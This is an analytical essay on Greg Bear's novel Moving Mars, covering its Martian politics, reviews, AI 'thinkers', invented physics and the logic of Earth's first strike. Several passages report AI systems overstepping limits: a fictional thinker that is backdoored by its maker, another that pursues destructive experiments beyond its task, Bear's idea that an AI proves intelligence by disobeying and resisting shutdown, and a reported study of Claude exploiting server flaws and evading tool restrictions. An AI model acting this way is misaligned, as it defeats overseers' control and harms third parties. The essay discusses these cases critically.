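# Greg Bear's Moving Mars: artificial thinkers and a physics that can change reality

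## The novel, its future Mars and its reception

Tor published *Moving Mars*, a science fiction novel by the American writer Greg Bear, in November 1993. The story runs from 2171 to 2184 on a Mars that people have lived on for about a century. It follows Casseia Majumdar from a student protest to the presidency of a Martian republic. Martian physicists learn to alter matter at will, Earth attacks out of fear of what they might do, and Casseia orders the physicists to move the planet to another star. Artificial minds, which Bear calls thinkers, advise the politicians and make the new physics workable. The novel won the Nebula Award, which professional science fiction writers vote on, and reviewers have disagreed about it ever since.

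### Bear and the Quantum Logic books

Bear (1951–2022) told the interviewer Knollenberg in *A Conversation with Greg Bear* that he sold his first story at fifteen and that his real breakthrough came in 1985, when *Blood Music* and *Eon* appeared. SF Encyclopedia's *Bear, Greg* puts six of his novels from 1985 to 1990 among the most important in hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that tries to keep its inventions consistent with known science. Bear was president of the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) from 1988 to 1990 and served on a citizens' council that advised on American space policy. He told Knollenberg that he worked by reading journals and textbooks, talking to scientists, and then giving them the manuscript to weed out errors.

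*Moving Mars* belongs to a loose future history that SF Encyclopedia lists as the Quantum Logic sequence. *Queen of Angels* (1990) takes place mostly in a Los Angeles transformed by nanotechnology, and one of its several plots follows an artificial intelligence as it becomes conscious. *Heads* (1990), a short novel set on the Moon, connects a search for absolute zero with a cryogenically frozen head that may be a cult leader's. *Moving Mars* came third, followed by *Slant* (1997), a direct sequel to *Queen of Angels*. Two later thrillers, *Quantico* and *Mariposa*, cover the near future of the sequence. Bear told the interviewer Means (2004), in *New Wave To Hard Science Fiction*, that he took his most powerful machines, the quantum logic thinkers, from the two 1990 books. New readers can still start with *Moving Mars*. Alex, who reviews for the blog *At Boundary's Edge*, read it as a standalone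 novel in 2026 and had many complaints, but did not mention missing an earlier volume.

### Mars in the 2170s

About five million people live on Bear's Mars, nearly all of them in tunnels, with technology a few upgrades behind Earth's, according to Speculiction's *Review of Moving Mars by Greg Bear* (2014). Casseia explains the politics in the opening chapters, which Macmillan publishes as a free sample. The first settlers came in groups of ten or more families and dug their warrens wherever they found water. They copied the Moon's settlers by forming syndicates called Binding Multiples, or BMs, which were part extended family and part corporation. Later arrivals could join a BM or found a new one, and few families stayed independent. The BMs divided the planet into districts, developed its resources together, and mostly treated one another as partners.

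Districts and BMs share political power on this Mars. Each district elects a governor, who licenses mining and settlement. Each BM's senior advocates and managers elect a syndic to look after the BM's interests. Governors and syndics sit together on a Council, where they rarely agree and follow procedures that nobody has fully written down.

The Statists want to replace all this with one constitution and one central government, as the Moon has already done. Their leader in 2171 is Freechild Dauble, governor of the largest district. Under her plan, the BMs would give up their syndics and Martians would have representatives by district only, which would end the BMs' political power. Her government has run on a trial basis for six months, and the Council is about to vote on making it permanent. At least five families have gone to court to stop it, most of them small ones that expect larger BMs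 to absorb them. The Statists call these opponents Gobacks.

Earth, the Moon and Mars form a linked economy, the Triple, and Earth would find it easier to trade with a single Martian government than with dozens of clans. Anderson (2019), in *Moving Mars by Greg Bear*, describes Earth's leaders as determined that Mars and the Moon should play a subservient economic role. couchtomoon (2014), in *Great story, but not for hard SF fans*, adds that Earth's longer-term aim is to pool the solar system's resources for travel to other stars.

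Many Martians therefore suspect that unity would mean control from outside, and Bear gives small reasons for this suspicion early in the novel. Most of the guards who march the students off campus are recent immigrants from Earth, and the students who keep their places come from BMs with strong economic ties to Earth. The summary of *Moving Mars* on Bear's website goes further, describing a colonial world that Earth's corporate interests govern and deny the best inventions. This overstates Earth's control in the opening chapters, where Martian families and governors run Mars. But Mars is not economically independent. For instance, it buys nearly all its thinkers from Earth and could not easily do without them.

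Cthulhu Writes' *Book Review* (2013) argues that the Martians' sometimes violent hatred of central authority seems to come from nowhere, since the BMs do not work especially well, a divided Mars plainly cannot stand up to Earth, and the government the Martians eventually form is a very loose federation. The opening chapters explain some of this hatred, because the small BMs are protecting their existence and Dauble has bullied and cheated her way to an agreement. But those are reasons to oppose Dauble, and they do not explain why so many Martians go on resisting a much milder plan after she has gone.

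Part of the missing explanation may be cultural. People on Bear's Earth accept constant psychological therapy, enhance their minds and bodies, and sometimes link their minds together, whereas Martians remain prickly individualists. Brothers Judd's *Moving Mars* interprets the whole conflict as one between security and freedom because of this difference. Bear does not make Earth's choice of security look foolish, though. By Anderson's account, Earth has never been happier, despite its crowding, and efficient recycling has ended its shortages.

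### The plot

In 2171 the chancellor of the University of Mars, a friend of Dauble's, shuts out more than eighty per cent of the students to prevent protests. Casseia, whose banking family prefers to stay out of politics, joins about ninety of them in abandoned tunnels, from which they plan to march on the campus. The protest appears to fail, but the Statist leaders later flee to Earth. In the tunnels she meets Charles Franklin, a physics student. They have a short affair, but she turns him down when she learns that he has applied to link his mind to a quantum logic thinker.

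A few years later she travels to Earth with her uncle Bithras to argue Mars's case before the US Senate. The talks fail, and she discovers that Earth has hidden virus-like code, called evolvons, in the thinkers it sells to Mars. Back on Mars, she marries Ilya Rabinovitch, whose clan is leading a new campaign for unity, and becomes vice-president of the new Federal Republic of Mars.

Charles and his colleagues, the Olympians, now reveal that they can change matter by changing the information that defines it. Earth learns of this and activates the evolvons, which throws Mars into chaos. The Olympians respond by moving the Martian moon Phobos into orbit around Earth and then returning it. Earth backs off and races to master the technique. Its next attacks kill the president and Ilya. Casseia, now president, does not let the elected representatives vote before she tells the Olympians to move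 Mars to a star about 10,000 light-years away. Charles makes the move with his mind joined to a thinker and loses much of his sanity as a result.

The Martians blame Casseia for the strange sun in their sky. They imprison her and the Olympians, later release them, and eventually honour them as the people who freed Mars.

Published summaries differ on some details. Kirkus Reviews' *Moving Mars* says that Earth opens hostilities using the evolvons, while Anderson doesn't mention them and writes of preemptive strikes. In the final assault, Speculiction describes robot soldiers that Earth grows on Mars by nanotechnology, whereas Anderson writes that Earth wipes out large parts of the planet with the Olympians' own technique. Both could be true, but the second matters because an Earth with that power could have destroyed Mars outright. The summaries also differ on the love story, as Anderson writes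 that Casseia lives out her life with the damaged Charles, while couchtomoon writes that the two never manage to connect.

### Casseia as a witness

Casseia tells all of this in a memoir written in old age. The contents page of the German edition, *Heimat Mars* (Bear, 2014), lists an afterword by the fictional Dr. Dane Johansen, who stresses the memoir's value as history, according to *Book Review* (Walters, 2020). Casseia moved the planet, so she is defending her own decision and choosing what the reader hears about it. Nearly everything the reader learns of Earth's intentions comes from her, and as a Martian politician she had good reason, then and later, to believe the worst of them.

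The narrator is not obviously lying. In the opening chapters she is hard on her younger self, and admits to daydreaming that a Statist might shoot her and that the family scandal would almost be worth it. She also includes the time her own people lock her up. But Cthulhu Writes found her "disingenuously naïve" about her influence on others, which makes it harder to trust her claim that she had no choice.

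### Awards and reviews

*Moving Mars* came out in the same year as Kim Stanley Robinson's *Green Mars*, the second volume of a trilogy about settling the planet, and lost two awards to it. *Green Mars* won the Hugo Award, which is voted on by members of the World Science Fiction Convention, and *Moving Mars* was one of the four other finalists, according to The Hugo Awards' *1994 Hugo Awards*. Readers of the trade magazine *Locus* also put *Green Mars* first and *Moving Mars* second, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1994*.

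*Moving Mars* did, however, win the Nebula. SFWA's *1994 Nebula Awards* lists it as best novel, ahead of nominees including Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower*, and Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nebula Awards 1995* shows *Green Mars* among the losing nominees. (The two dates refer to the same prize, because SFWA counts by award year and the ceremony took place in New York in April 1995.) The readers of another magazine also chose Bear's book over Robinson's, as Science Fiction Awards Database's *Science Fiction Chronicle Readers Poll 1994* shows, so the split was not simply between writers and fans. *Dreaming About Other Worlds* (1994) reports, with some indignation, that the judges of the John W. Campbell Memorial Award gave no first prize that year and placed *Moving Mars* third.

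Reviewers tended to admire the ideas but disagreed about the rest. Kirkus Reviews called the invention stunning but the politics, plot and characters mundane, and said Bear's storytelling never comes close to the brilliance of his ideas. The *Washington Post Book World*, as quoted by Tor Publishing Group, thought the biological and physical speculation was the best thing in the novel because it shapes the story, where a lesser writer would have used it as decoration. *Publishers Weekly* disagreed with Kirkus about the politics. Its review, reprinted on Macmillan's *Moving Mars* page, found no recent science fiction novel more believable about how politics and science work. Publishers choose which reviews to quote, so the praise on those two pages doesn't show how reviewers responded on average.

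Later readers have been less enthusiastic. John Walker, who had enjoyed Bear's more recent work, wrote in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2005) that he was surprised to find the story disappointing, though he gave no reasons and conceded that most science fiction authors and fans evidently disagreed with him. Alex gave the novel three stars out of five in May 2026. He liked the long time span, the politics and the ideas about how artificial intelligence might serve a colony, but disliked nearly everything about their execution. He thought the narrator was too dull to have written a memoir, and that the method of moving Mars, on which the whole plot depends, was handwaving.

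That last complaint is common enough to take seriously. couchtomoon enjoyed the book but called the physics "mind/computer hocus-pocus", and Cthulhu Writes found it frustrating because it is explained too much for fantasy and too little to be believable. SF Encyclopedia is more favorable about what may be the same trait, saying that Bear may not support every speculation about Mars as closely as Robinson does, but crediting Bear with a freer sweep.

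Alex praised Bear for not painting his politics in black and white, but Speculiction thought he did so in the second half, where a subtle account of a young woman growing up turns into a war between good Martians and bad Earth. That reviewer read the ending as a retelling of the American legend of the Pilgrims, in which principled people escape oppression by leaving for a new world, and thought the murderous robots were there to make leaving look right. The two readings are easier to reconcile because the novel is Casseia's memoir. She can see several sides to a quarrel as a student, but by the time she is president she has just lost her husband to one of those sides.

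### What Bear said his fiction was for

Bear was wary of calling his work cautionary, though a novel in which a new technology ends with a planet in flight looks like a cautionary tale. In 2004 Means suggested to him that cyberpunk writers imagined bad futures while writers of hard science fiction were optimists. Bear agreed that it was "an incredible time to be alive", then said that in his own fiction he wrote "neither utopia nor dystopia" and aimed at a believable world similar to the real one in its basic principles. He recommended science fiction as a kind of immunisation against future shock, on the theory that people who have already met strange ideas in stories will find them less frightening in life.

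Bear was talking about his work in general, eleven years after *Moving Mars*, so the remark doesn't establish what he meant by any one scene. But it was considered, since Means sent him the transcript and he polished it before publication. It is evidence against reading the novel as a prediction or as a plea to leave dangerous physics alone. It is compatible with a more modest warning about what reasonably decent people on two planets might do to each other once one side has such a power and the other knows it.

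In the same interview, Bear described his politics as "strongly anti-elite" and said he disliked groups that gain advantage by stepping on other people's necks. The Martian revolt fits that view, but the ending is harder to reconcile with it, because a handful of physicists and a president who wasn't elected for that purpose settle the future of five million people in an afternoon.

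## Thinkers: artificial advisers and three ways they fail

The physicists and the president who decide Mars's future depend on artificial minds called thinkers, which advise the politicians, support the planet's essential services, and make the new physics work. The thinkers fail in three ways. Earth sabotages them with code it hid in them at the factory, a quantum logic (QL) thinker nearly wrecks a voyage because it becomes interested in something else, and Charles Franklin suffers lasting damage from joining his mind to a QL thinker. These failures have such different causes that fixing one would do little to prevent the others.

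### Computers, thinkers and QL thinkers

Bear explained his terms to Means in 2004. An ordinary computer runs formal programs, in which somebody has spelled out the steps. Thinkers can also handle "non-formal programming", in which a person asks a question in ordinary speech and they give a rational or useful answer, "should they feel so inclined". Bear added that thinkers are more like users, meaning programmers, than like programs or tools. This makes a large practical difference, because anyone who consults a thinker needs its cooperation.

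Bear was willing to make these machines quite human. When Means brought up the computer that writes poetry in *Queen of Angels*, Bear replied that thinkers would write poetry at least as much as teenagers do, perhaps out of the same frustration at not being able to express their emotions clearly. The thinkers in *Moving Mars* seem more restrained. Speculiction places them beyond the limited machines of 2014 but well short of the fully human robots in much other science fiction. couchtomoon complained of "generic-voiced" AIs that spout scientific babble while the physicists work.

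A QL thinker uses the logic of the quantum level, where particles do not behave like everyday objects, to explore a variety of answers. Bear said it would sometimes answer a question its user might have asked in another universe instead of the one the user asked. He thought this could be frustrating. It seems worse than that, because the answer may be correct for the other question, so the user can't just check it for errors and has to work out which question it answers.

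Bear said that real quantum computers, which use quantum processes to solve formal problems, take "quite a different approach" from his QL thinkers. He admitted that the QL thinkers in *Heads* were "kind of spooky and mystical". They are better read as a way of imagining a very useful and very foreign mind than as a forecast about hardware.

### Alice

The Majumdar family's thinker is Alice, named after *Alice in Wonderland*. She accompanies Casseia on the mission to Earth. Brothers Judd quotes part of a conversation between the two that shows what such an adviser can do.

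Alice concludes that human groups and thinkers could eventually become so integrated that nobody could tell them apart, and that she would be unable to model such a society. Casseia says sardonically that she doesn't want to be there when that happens. Alice finds the prospect intriguing and points out that people could still choose to simulate being isolated individuals. Casseia answers that they would then be lonely, and her voice catches. She haltingly admits that she is lonely herself and longs to belong to a just cause, speaking to Alice "as if she were a confidant and not an examiner". Alice tells her that this wish is a force in history that many people regard as inevitable, which Casseia calls scary.

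Alice advises Casseia fairly well here. She says where her model stops working, doesn't flatter, and connects a private feeling to the political question they face. But Casseia, on her way to negotiate for Mars, has just revealed her deepest weakness to a machine that is assessing her. Alice's views are also closer to those of Earth, where people already link their minds, than to those of most Martians. Nothing in the exchange suggests that she is steering Casseia towards those views, but Casseia would have trouble noticing if she were, and Earth makes almost all the thinkers that Martians use.

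### Evolvons

Earth puts evolvons, the hidden code that Casseia learns about on this mission, into thinkers during manufacture. The Martians can't detect the code, so they can't declare any particular machine free of it. They fear that Earth could take control of every thinker on Mars and cripple essential operations. Earth later does cripple essential operations.

Bear doesn't explain why nobody can find the code, but a talk he gave two years after the novel suggests a reason. In his *Speech* (1995) to a conference on petaflops computers, which perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, he used "evolvon" in a neutral sense, for any unit that learns and adapts in order to grow. He expected that programs for these machines would become too big for people to write and debug. Programmers might instead let small pieces of code compete, keep the short and efficient ones, and let these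 "code evolvons" assemble themselves into larger structures. If Earth's factories grow thinkers this way, nobody wrote most of the code inside them, and there is no clean original to compare it with. Sabotage would look like the rest of the code. Bear did not draw this conclusion, and the talk may not describe how thinkers are made in the novel.

Inspection is therefore little use against evolvons. Local manufacture would help much more, because Earth would lose its opportunity to plant them. But it would be slow, since Martian technology lags behind Earth's, and it would give the same opportunity to whichever Binding Multiple ran the factory, a serious risk when the clans compete with one another.

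Bear's talk suggests a compromise. He imagined mass-produced computers going to "school rooms" at the factory, where each would evolve its own programming and those with poor grades would be wiped and recycled. Martians could try to buy blank machines and run the school rooms on Mars. That would protect them from hostile software, though not from anything Earth had built into the hardware. Another precaution would be to run air and water on simple computers and keep thinkers for advice. The evolvons would remain, but Earth could shut down less with them. Casseia learns about them well before Earth uses them, so the Martians have some time to start.

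A dispute over AI chips has raised a similar problem. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of these chips, over fears that its H20 model can be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contain mature technology for both, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. The regulator also cited the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require location tracking in export-controlled AI chips (Quartz, *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*). Nvidia denied that its chips contain any "kill switches" (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips*).

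The bill was still pending in November 2026, when Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures that Congress might add to its annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

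The Chinese regulator and the Martians face the same problem, since a buyer who can't fully inspect a complicated foreign product must trust the seller or go without. Otherwise the two cases are not very alike. In the novel, Earth has planted the evolvons, whereas Nvidia denies that its chips contain the switches. The American bill is public and concerns where chips are, and it would not have to give anyone the power to disable them. A chip buyer can also run its own software on the hardware, whereas Mars buys the mind and the hardware together.

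### The voyage on Phobos

Once the Olympians have learned to move Phobos, they travel on it to another planetary system to see whether Mars could go there. Casseia goes with them as the government's representative, and Charles makes the jump with his mind linked to a QL thinker. They find that Mars could make the move, but the expedition almost ends in disaster because the thinker is distracted by other "truths", further ways of rewriting matter that the new physics seems to allow. It wants to try them, including some that would be destructive.

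The thinker on Phobos behaves much as Bear's later description suggests, because QL thinkers are made to explore a variety of answers. It means no one there any harm, but it is connected to a technique that changes reality, so when it tries out an answer, that answer becomes real. A stray answer from an adviser like Alice only wastes someone's time.

Inspection would not have caught this failure, because there was no foreign code to find. Building the thinker on Mars would not have prevented it either. Neither Kirkus Reviews nor Anderson explains how the Olympians' QL thinker escapes the evolvons. If it escapes them because Martians built it, then Mars had already stopped relying on an untrustworthy supplier, and the thinker still nearly killed the crew.

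Better design is more promising. The Olympians could let the thinker explore any number of truths in calculation, but physically prevent it from carrying out any change except the one the crew had agreed on. But they use a QL thinker because they can't do the work themselves, and this safeguard needs someone who can tell whether a step is necessary or an experiment while the thinker is taking it. Only Charles is close enough to its reasoning to try.

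### What the link does to Charles

Charles's link to the thinker imposes its will on his own, so he too feels the pull to test every truth, dangerous or not. He holds out on the Phobos voyage. When he links again to move Mars, the temptation nearly overcomes him, and resisting it harms him badly. In the bleakest account of that harm he loses his mind, but Anderson says only that his grasp of the normal world is "seriously impaired".

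Anderson blames his prolonged contact with quantum logic. If exposure does the harm, the Olympians could have reduced it with shorter sessions or by having several people take turns, and they had fair warning from the first voyage. If the harm comes from fighting the machine's desires, shorter sessions would help less, and the remedy would be a thinker that didn't want to try everything. The published accounts fit either explanation. By the time of the second link, Earth is attacking and nobody has time to find out which is right.

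According to Anderson, Charles had applied for such a link while he was still a student. His willingness matters to whether the Olympians wronged him. It matters less to everybody else on Mars, because they are relying on him alone to restrain a machine while it is changing what he wants. A second person outside the link who could break it would be an obvious improvement, but breaking it partway through moving a planet might be worse than leaving it alone.

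### Bear's views on machine minds

In the 1995 talk, Bear predicted that machines that programmed themselves would ask for information and abilities their designers had never thought of, and so would soon become tool-users themselves. He thought programmers might become little more than "black-box checkers", or might come to see the machines as their offspring. Thinkers might even regard their programmers as tools. He also said that any evolvon has a built-in drive to expand and to survive changing conditions. A mind built from such parts could be expected to want things nobody had asked it to want, as the thinker on Phobos does.

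In his essay *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, Bear took up the idea that machines, like children, need to be brought up. He argued that Frankenstein's monster goes wrong because its maker never gives it a moral education. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order, and a law he added later lets a robot harm one person for the good of humanity. Bear observed that a robot must interpret its circumstances to apply such a law, and therefore needs something like a conscience. He then asked what would happen if a robot with a quantum logic brain had to kill somebody in one branch of reality so that humanity would survive in all the others. To the people in that branch, the robot would look like a murderer or a broken machine, and they could not check its reasons.

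A conscience may require a kind of self-awareness that intelligence does not. In *Minds that only mimic complete self-awareness* (2006), a thread on Bear's discussion board, the reader Edmund Horner asked about the damaged people in Bear's novels who pass for normal. Bear replied that a consistent theme of his work was "problem-solving intelligence without overt self-awareness". He said he knew from his own writing that most of the work happens well below conscious perception. He added that social animals need self-awareness, or something like it, to model their place in a group and predict how others will react to them, and that individuals without it may lose some of their inhibitions.

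Bear was talking about people, and in the same reply he insisted that human beings are unlike any machine anyone has designed. Still, his distinction fits the two kinds of thinker in *Moving Mars* well. Alice spends her time among humans and is good at judging how Casseia feels. The QL thinker solves problems that no human can, but shows no sign of considering how its passengers would react to an experiment on the matter around them.

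Bear's test for machine intelligence is harder to defend. When Means mentioned generative art, which draws on an intelligence other than the artist's own, Bear answered that such a program is still more a tool than an intelligence. It becomes an intelligence only "when it disobeys the artist" and finds a way to keep working after the artist tries to shut it down. The QL thinker would pass at least the first half of this test. But a computer worm also keeps running after its victims try to stop it, and nobody thinks worms are intelligent. A very capable mind, meanwhile, might do as it was told because it agreed with the instructions. Disobedience shows at most that a system is pursuing something other than the order it has just received. Bear did not treat it as something to welcome. On Robohub's *Robots Podcast* (2010), he discussed how much responsibility AIs should have and how to apply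 Asimov's rules so that people don't lose control.

In the same 2004 interview, Bear said, "We can't create artificial intelligences." He added that people couldn't even make a good language recognition system, and suggested that anyone who doubted it try discussing their personal problems with a delivery company's phone computer. His description was fair in 2004 but is now out of date. People instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which is Bear's non-formal programming, and the systems answer, write software and carry out long tasks on the internet. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, then run tests to find out what they will do, so the "black-box checkers" of 1995 now exist too.

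Some of those tests now reveal a kind of disobedience. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to a summary by the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", because the model couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped.

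Claude and Bear's QL thinker both broke limits that the people in charge had taken for granted, and neither meant any harm. The QL thinker lost interest in its task, while Claude was too determined to complete its own, which makes Claude's problem easier to work on. Anthropic thinks that stating more clearly what was allowed might have prevented some of the cases, though it also relies on further training and automated filters, since people set ambiguous tasks every day. It isn't clear that any wording would have kept the QL thinker interested in the voyage. Anthropic could also switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its safeguards. The crew of Phobos had no such option, because they needed the thinker to get home.

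## The physics of descriptors and why Earth strikes first

The crew of Phobos depends on the thinker to apply the physics that lets people edit matter. Earth attacks Mars for possessing this physics, although Mars has used it against nobody. Knowing what the Olympians can do with it helps in judging Earth's reasons.

### How tweaking works

In Bear's physics, a particle is nothing more than a list of properties, such as mass, charge and position. Each property is a descriptor, and Anderson describes matter in the novel as, in essence, a series of them. The idea starts with what Brothers Judd calls Charles's intuition that the universe is a matrix of information.

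Descriptors exist at an underlying level called the Bell Continuum. Kirkus Reviews places it at absolute zero, the temperature that the physicists in *Heads* were trying to reach. With a QL thinker's help, the Olympians can reach a descriptor there and change it, which they call tweaking. The object it describes then becomes whatever its new descriptors specify.

Changing an object's descriptor for position puts it somewhere else without moving it through the space between. Distance makes no difference, because a faraway position is just another value. The method works for a moon or planet as well as for a particle.

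If the Olympians change the descriptors that distinguish matter from antimatter, one becomes the other. Matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact and release all their mass as energy. One gram of converted matter meeting one gram of ordinary matter would release about 43 kilotons, roughly three times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Olympians can do this to a distant target because they can reach descriptors anywhere. Kirkus Reviews also lists instant communication, which presumably means changing something far away that a person there can read.

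Alex's complaint about handwaving is a fair criticism of the science, but it matters less for the politics, which depend on what the technique can do and how fast.

### Kantor's *Information Mechanics*

A profile of Bear from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, traces this physics to a treatise by Frederick Kantor. According to the profile, in both *Moving Mars* and *Anvil of Stars*, Bear's novel from the previous year, particles exchange information that people can alter at the "bit level". The two books belong to different series, so Bear seems to have reused the physics without the rest of the setting.

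The profile dates the treatise to 1967, which is almost certainly wrong. A library record shows that Wiley published Kantor's *Information Mechanics* in 1977, and Kantor (1982) cites the book with the same year. The credit is plausible but thinly supported, because the profile gives it in a parenthesis without a source and Bear did not mention Kantor when Means asked him about quantum logic.

Kantor was trying to explain the physics we have. His article starts from how physical systems represent information and goes on to gravity, relations among the constants of nature, and the reddening of light from distant galaxies. It also has some thoughts on making "hardware" out of "software", which is close in spirit to tweaking. But describing the world as information does not give anyone a way to rewrite it, and Bear needed one for his plot.

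### Where Bear leaves real physics

The Bell Continuum is presumably named after John Bell, the physicist who proved a theorem in 1964 about how quantum mechanics links distant particles. Suppose a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Earth and the other to Mars, and people on each planet measure a property called spin, which is either up or down. If they measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results. If their directions differ by an angle θ, they get the same result with probability sin²(θ/2). Bell showed that these probabilities can't all be reproduced if the particles' results were fixed at the start, unless some influence passes between the distant measurements.

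This can't be used to send a message. The person on Mars gets up half the time and down half the time, whatever the person on Earth does. Turning the detector on Earth changes how well the two lists of results match, but nobody can see the match until one person radios their list to the other.

Bear's physics could get around this. In David Bohm's 1952 interpretation of quantum mechanics, particles have exact positions that affect one another instantly, but nobody can know or set those positions precisely enough to send a signal. Antony Valentini argued in 1991 that someone who escaped that limit could signal faster than light. Being able to read and edit descriptors would give people roughly that ability. No experiment has found a way to do this, and instant signals would also cause a problem, because relativity would let suitably moving observers use them to send messages into their own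 past.

Energy is also a problem. To get from Mars's orbit around the Sun to Earth's, Phobos would have to lose, by a rough calculation, more energy than humanity would use in two thousand years at its present rate, and none of the reviews mentions where that energy goes.

Samuel Delany, whom Means interviewed for the same issue as Bear, quoted a critic's rule that the best science fiction "does not contravene what is known to be known". Tweaking breaks that rule. One Goodreads reader objected that quantum logic is a real field of study and that thinking hard about it won't alter reality.

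### From rumours to the final assault

According to Anderson, people on Earth are already talking about a coming "paradigm shift" when Casseia visits. Charles is also there, working on a classified project, and answers her only with a cryptic message. Someone on Earth may therefore have known part of the research before the Martian government did.

Back on Mars, the Olympians tell the country's leaders what they can do. The leaders are so frightened that they decide to use tweaking only as a last resort. Charles then tests it by turning part of a sample into antimatter, which shows Earth how powerful the discovery is. Earth steps up its efforts to copy it and activates the evolvons. The attack unites Martians behind a government that many had resisted. Earth demands that Mars accept a junior position and let Earth take control.

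The Olympians respond by moving Phobos into orbit around Earth and then returning it to Mars. Phobos is about 22 kilometres across, roughly twice the width of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and anyone who can move it into Earth orbit could presumably also crash it into a city. couchtomoon says the scientists move it out of spite. Anderson calls it a warning, which fits better, since they return it. Earth withdraws its demands and works harder on copying the technique. The Olympians make their scouting voyage, and soon afterwards Earth launches its final assault.

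In Anderson's version of that assault, Earth uses tweaking and not robots. There is some support for this in a *Library Journal* review on Macmillan's page, according to which Earth had stolen the Martians' technology by then. Earth probably used robots first and tweaking later, but this is unclear from the published accounts, as is whether Earth stole the technique or rediscovered it.

### The case for striking first

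Casseia's memoir is a poor place to look for a fair statement of Earth's reasons. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. Tweaking gives no warning and allows no defence.
2. Its peaceful and military uses look the same from outside.
3. Nobody can trust a promise not to use it as a weapon.
4. Each demonstration tells rivals that it can be done, so they will soon have it too.
5. Each side therefore does better by striking first.

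Even if the first four claims are all true, the conclusion does not follow. Striking first helps only if the strike stops the other side from hitting back. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The meeting is so dangerous because whoever shoots first probably won't be shot. Schelling therefore cared more about whether each side's weapons could survive an attack than about how many it had.

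Missiles on submarines can arrive very quickly and are extremely hard to stop, but they tend to discourage a first strike because the enemy can't find the submarines. A lack of warning and defence is therefore not enough on its own to provoke a first strike. Earth and Mars never reach the nuclear stalemate or mutually assured destruction to which some Goodreads readers compare their conflict. An attack on Mars might kill the few people who know how to carry out its threat of destruction, so Mars can't guarantee that it could retaliate.

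**Secure retaliation.** Mars's best military answer to the threat of a first strike was probably to hide a second team somewhere Earth would never look, with orders to return and retaliate if Mars was destroyed. The Olympians could have done this, since they had already taken Phobos to another planetary system. The team would have needed another QL thinker and another person able to link with one. The thinker on the Phobos voyage had nearly killed everybody, and leaving another idle beside a weapon that could destroy Earth would have been a serious risk. Mars would also have had to convince Earth that the team would kill people in revenge for a planet that no longer existed.

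Inspectors can often tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one, because reactor fuel usually has a much lower concentration of uranium-235 than bomb material, and enriching it takes time. Tweaking involves no such delay, since a team could send messages one day and destroy a city the next with the same equipment. Inspectors could still enforce a complete ban, under which any thinker connected to the Bell Continuum would be a violation, or they could join every team and approve each tweak. Both plans work only at sites the inspectors know about. A ban would also take away Mars's only counterweight to Earth, a large concession for the smaller side. A passage of the novel quoted in David Switzer's blog review *Moving Mars* (2022) puts Earth's population at "thirty thousand millions", or six thousand people for every Martian.

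**Promises.** James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why good intentions may not be enough to keep the peace. War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fail because each has private information and a reason to bluff, or because neither can bind itself to keep the agreement. Suppose a side wins with probability *f* if it strikes first and *s* if it strikes second, and everything at stake is worth 1. A settlement can hold without outside enforcement only if *f* − *s* is no greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. If tweaking makes the first striker certain to win, *f* − *s* is 1, so peace lasts only if those costs at least equal the value of everything at stake. A hidden second team would bring *f* and *s* closer together.

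Fearon also explains why Earth might attack a Mars that has no plans to harm it. A declining power may fight now because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Anderson calls Earth's attacks preemptive, which usually means that the attacker expects to be attacked very soon. Fearon would call them preventive, because Mars was not preparing an attack but within a few years could have dictated terms to Earth on trade, resources or anything else.

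Earth should have given Mars's restraint some weight. While Mars alone had the technique, it could have destroyed Earth, but instead it moved a moon and put it back. This is better evidence of its intentions than a promise, but it is little help in predicting what the next Martian government would do.

Mars could have given Earth the technique openly, which would have removed the fear of a permanent Martian monopoly. But without hidden teams on both sides, each planet could then destroy the other without warning, which would be worse than the problem sharing was meant to solve. Sharing would also put more QL thinkers in contact with the Bell Continuum. It makes sense under joint control, or once each side can retaliate even after a surprise attack, but would be reckless as a first step.

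**Secrecy.** Keeping the weapon secret would have avoided frightening Earth, but a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Secrecy was also probably no longer possible by the time of the test, given the rumours and Charles's work on Earth. Mars might have gained some time by skipping the test, but Earth would still have been guessing at the technique's limits, and frightened governments tend to overestimate. The claim about demonstrations is the strongest of the four, because a rival that knows something is possible is spared years of doubt about whether to fund it. If Earth stole the technique, however, better security might have helped Mars more than leaving Phobos where it was.

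### The choice in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how fear could lead Earth to attack. Suppose war would do Earth 20 units of harm and ruin at Martian hands would do 100. The expected harm from not attacking is the chance of ruin multiplied by 100, so Earth will attack once it puts that chance above 20 per cent.

| Stage | Cost of war | Chance of ruin | Expected loss from waiting | Earth's choice |
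|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 20 | 10% | 10 | Wait |
| Antimatter test | 20 | 30% | 30 | Attack |
| Phobos warning | 60 | 50% | 50 | Back off |
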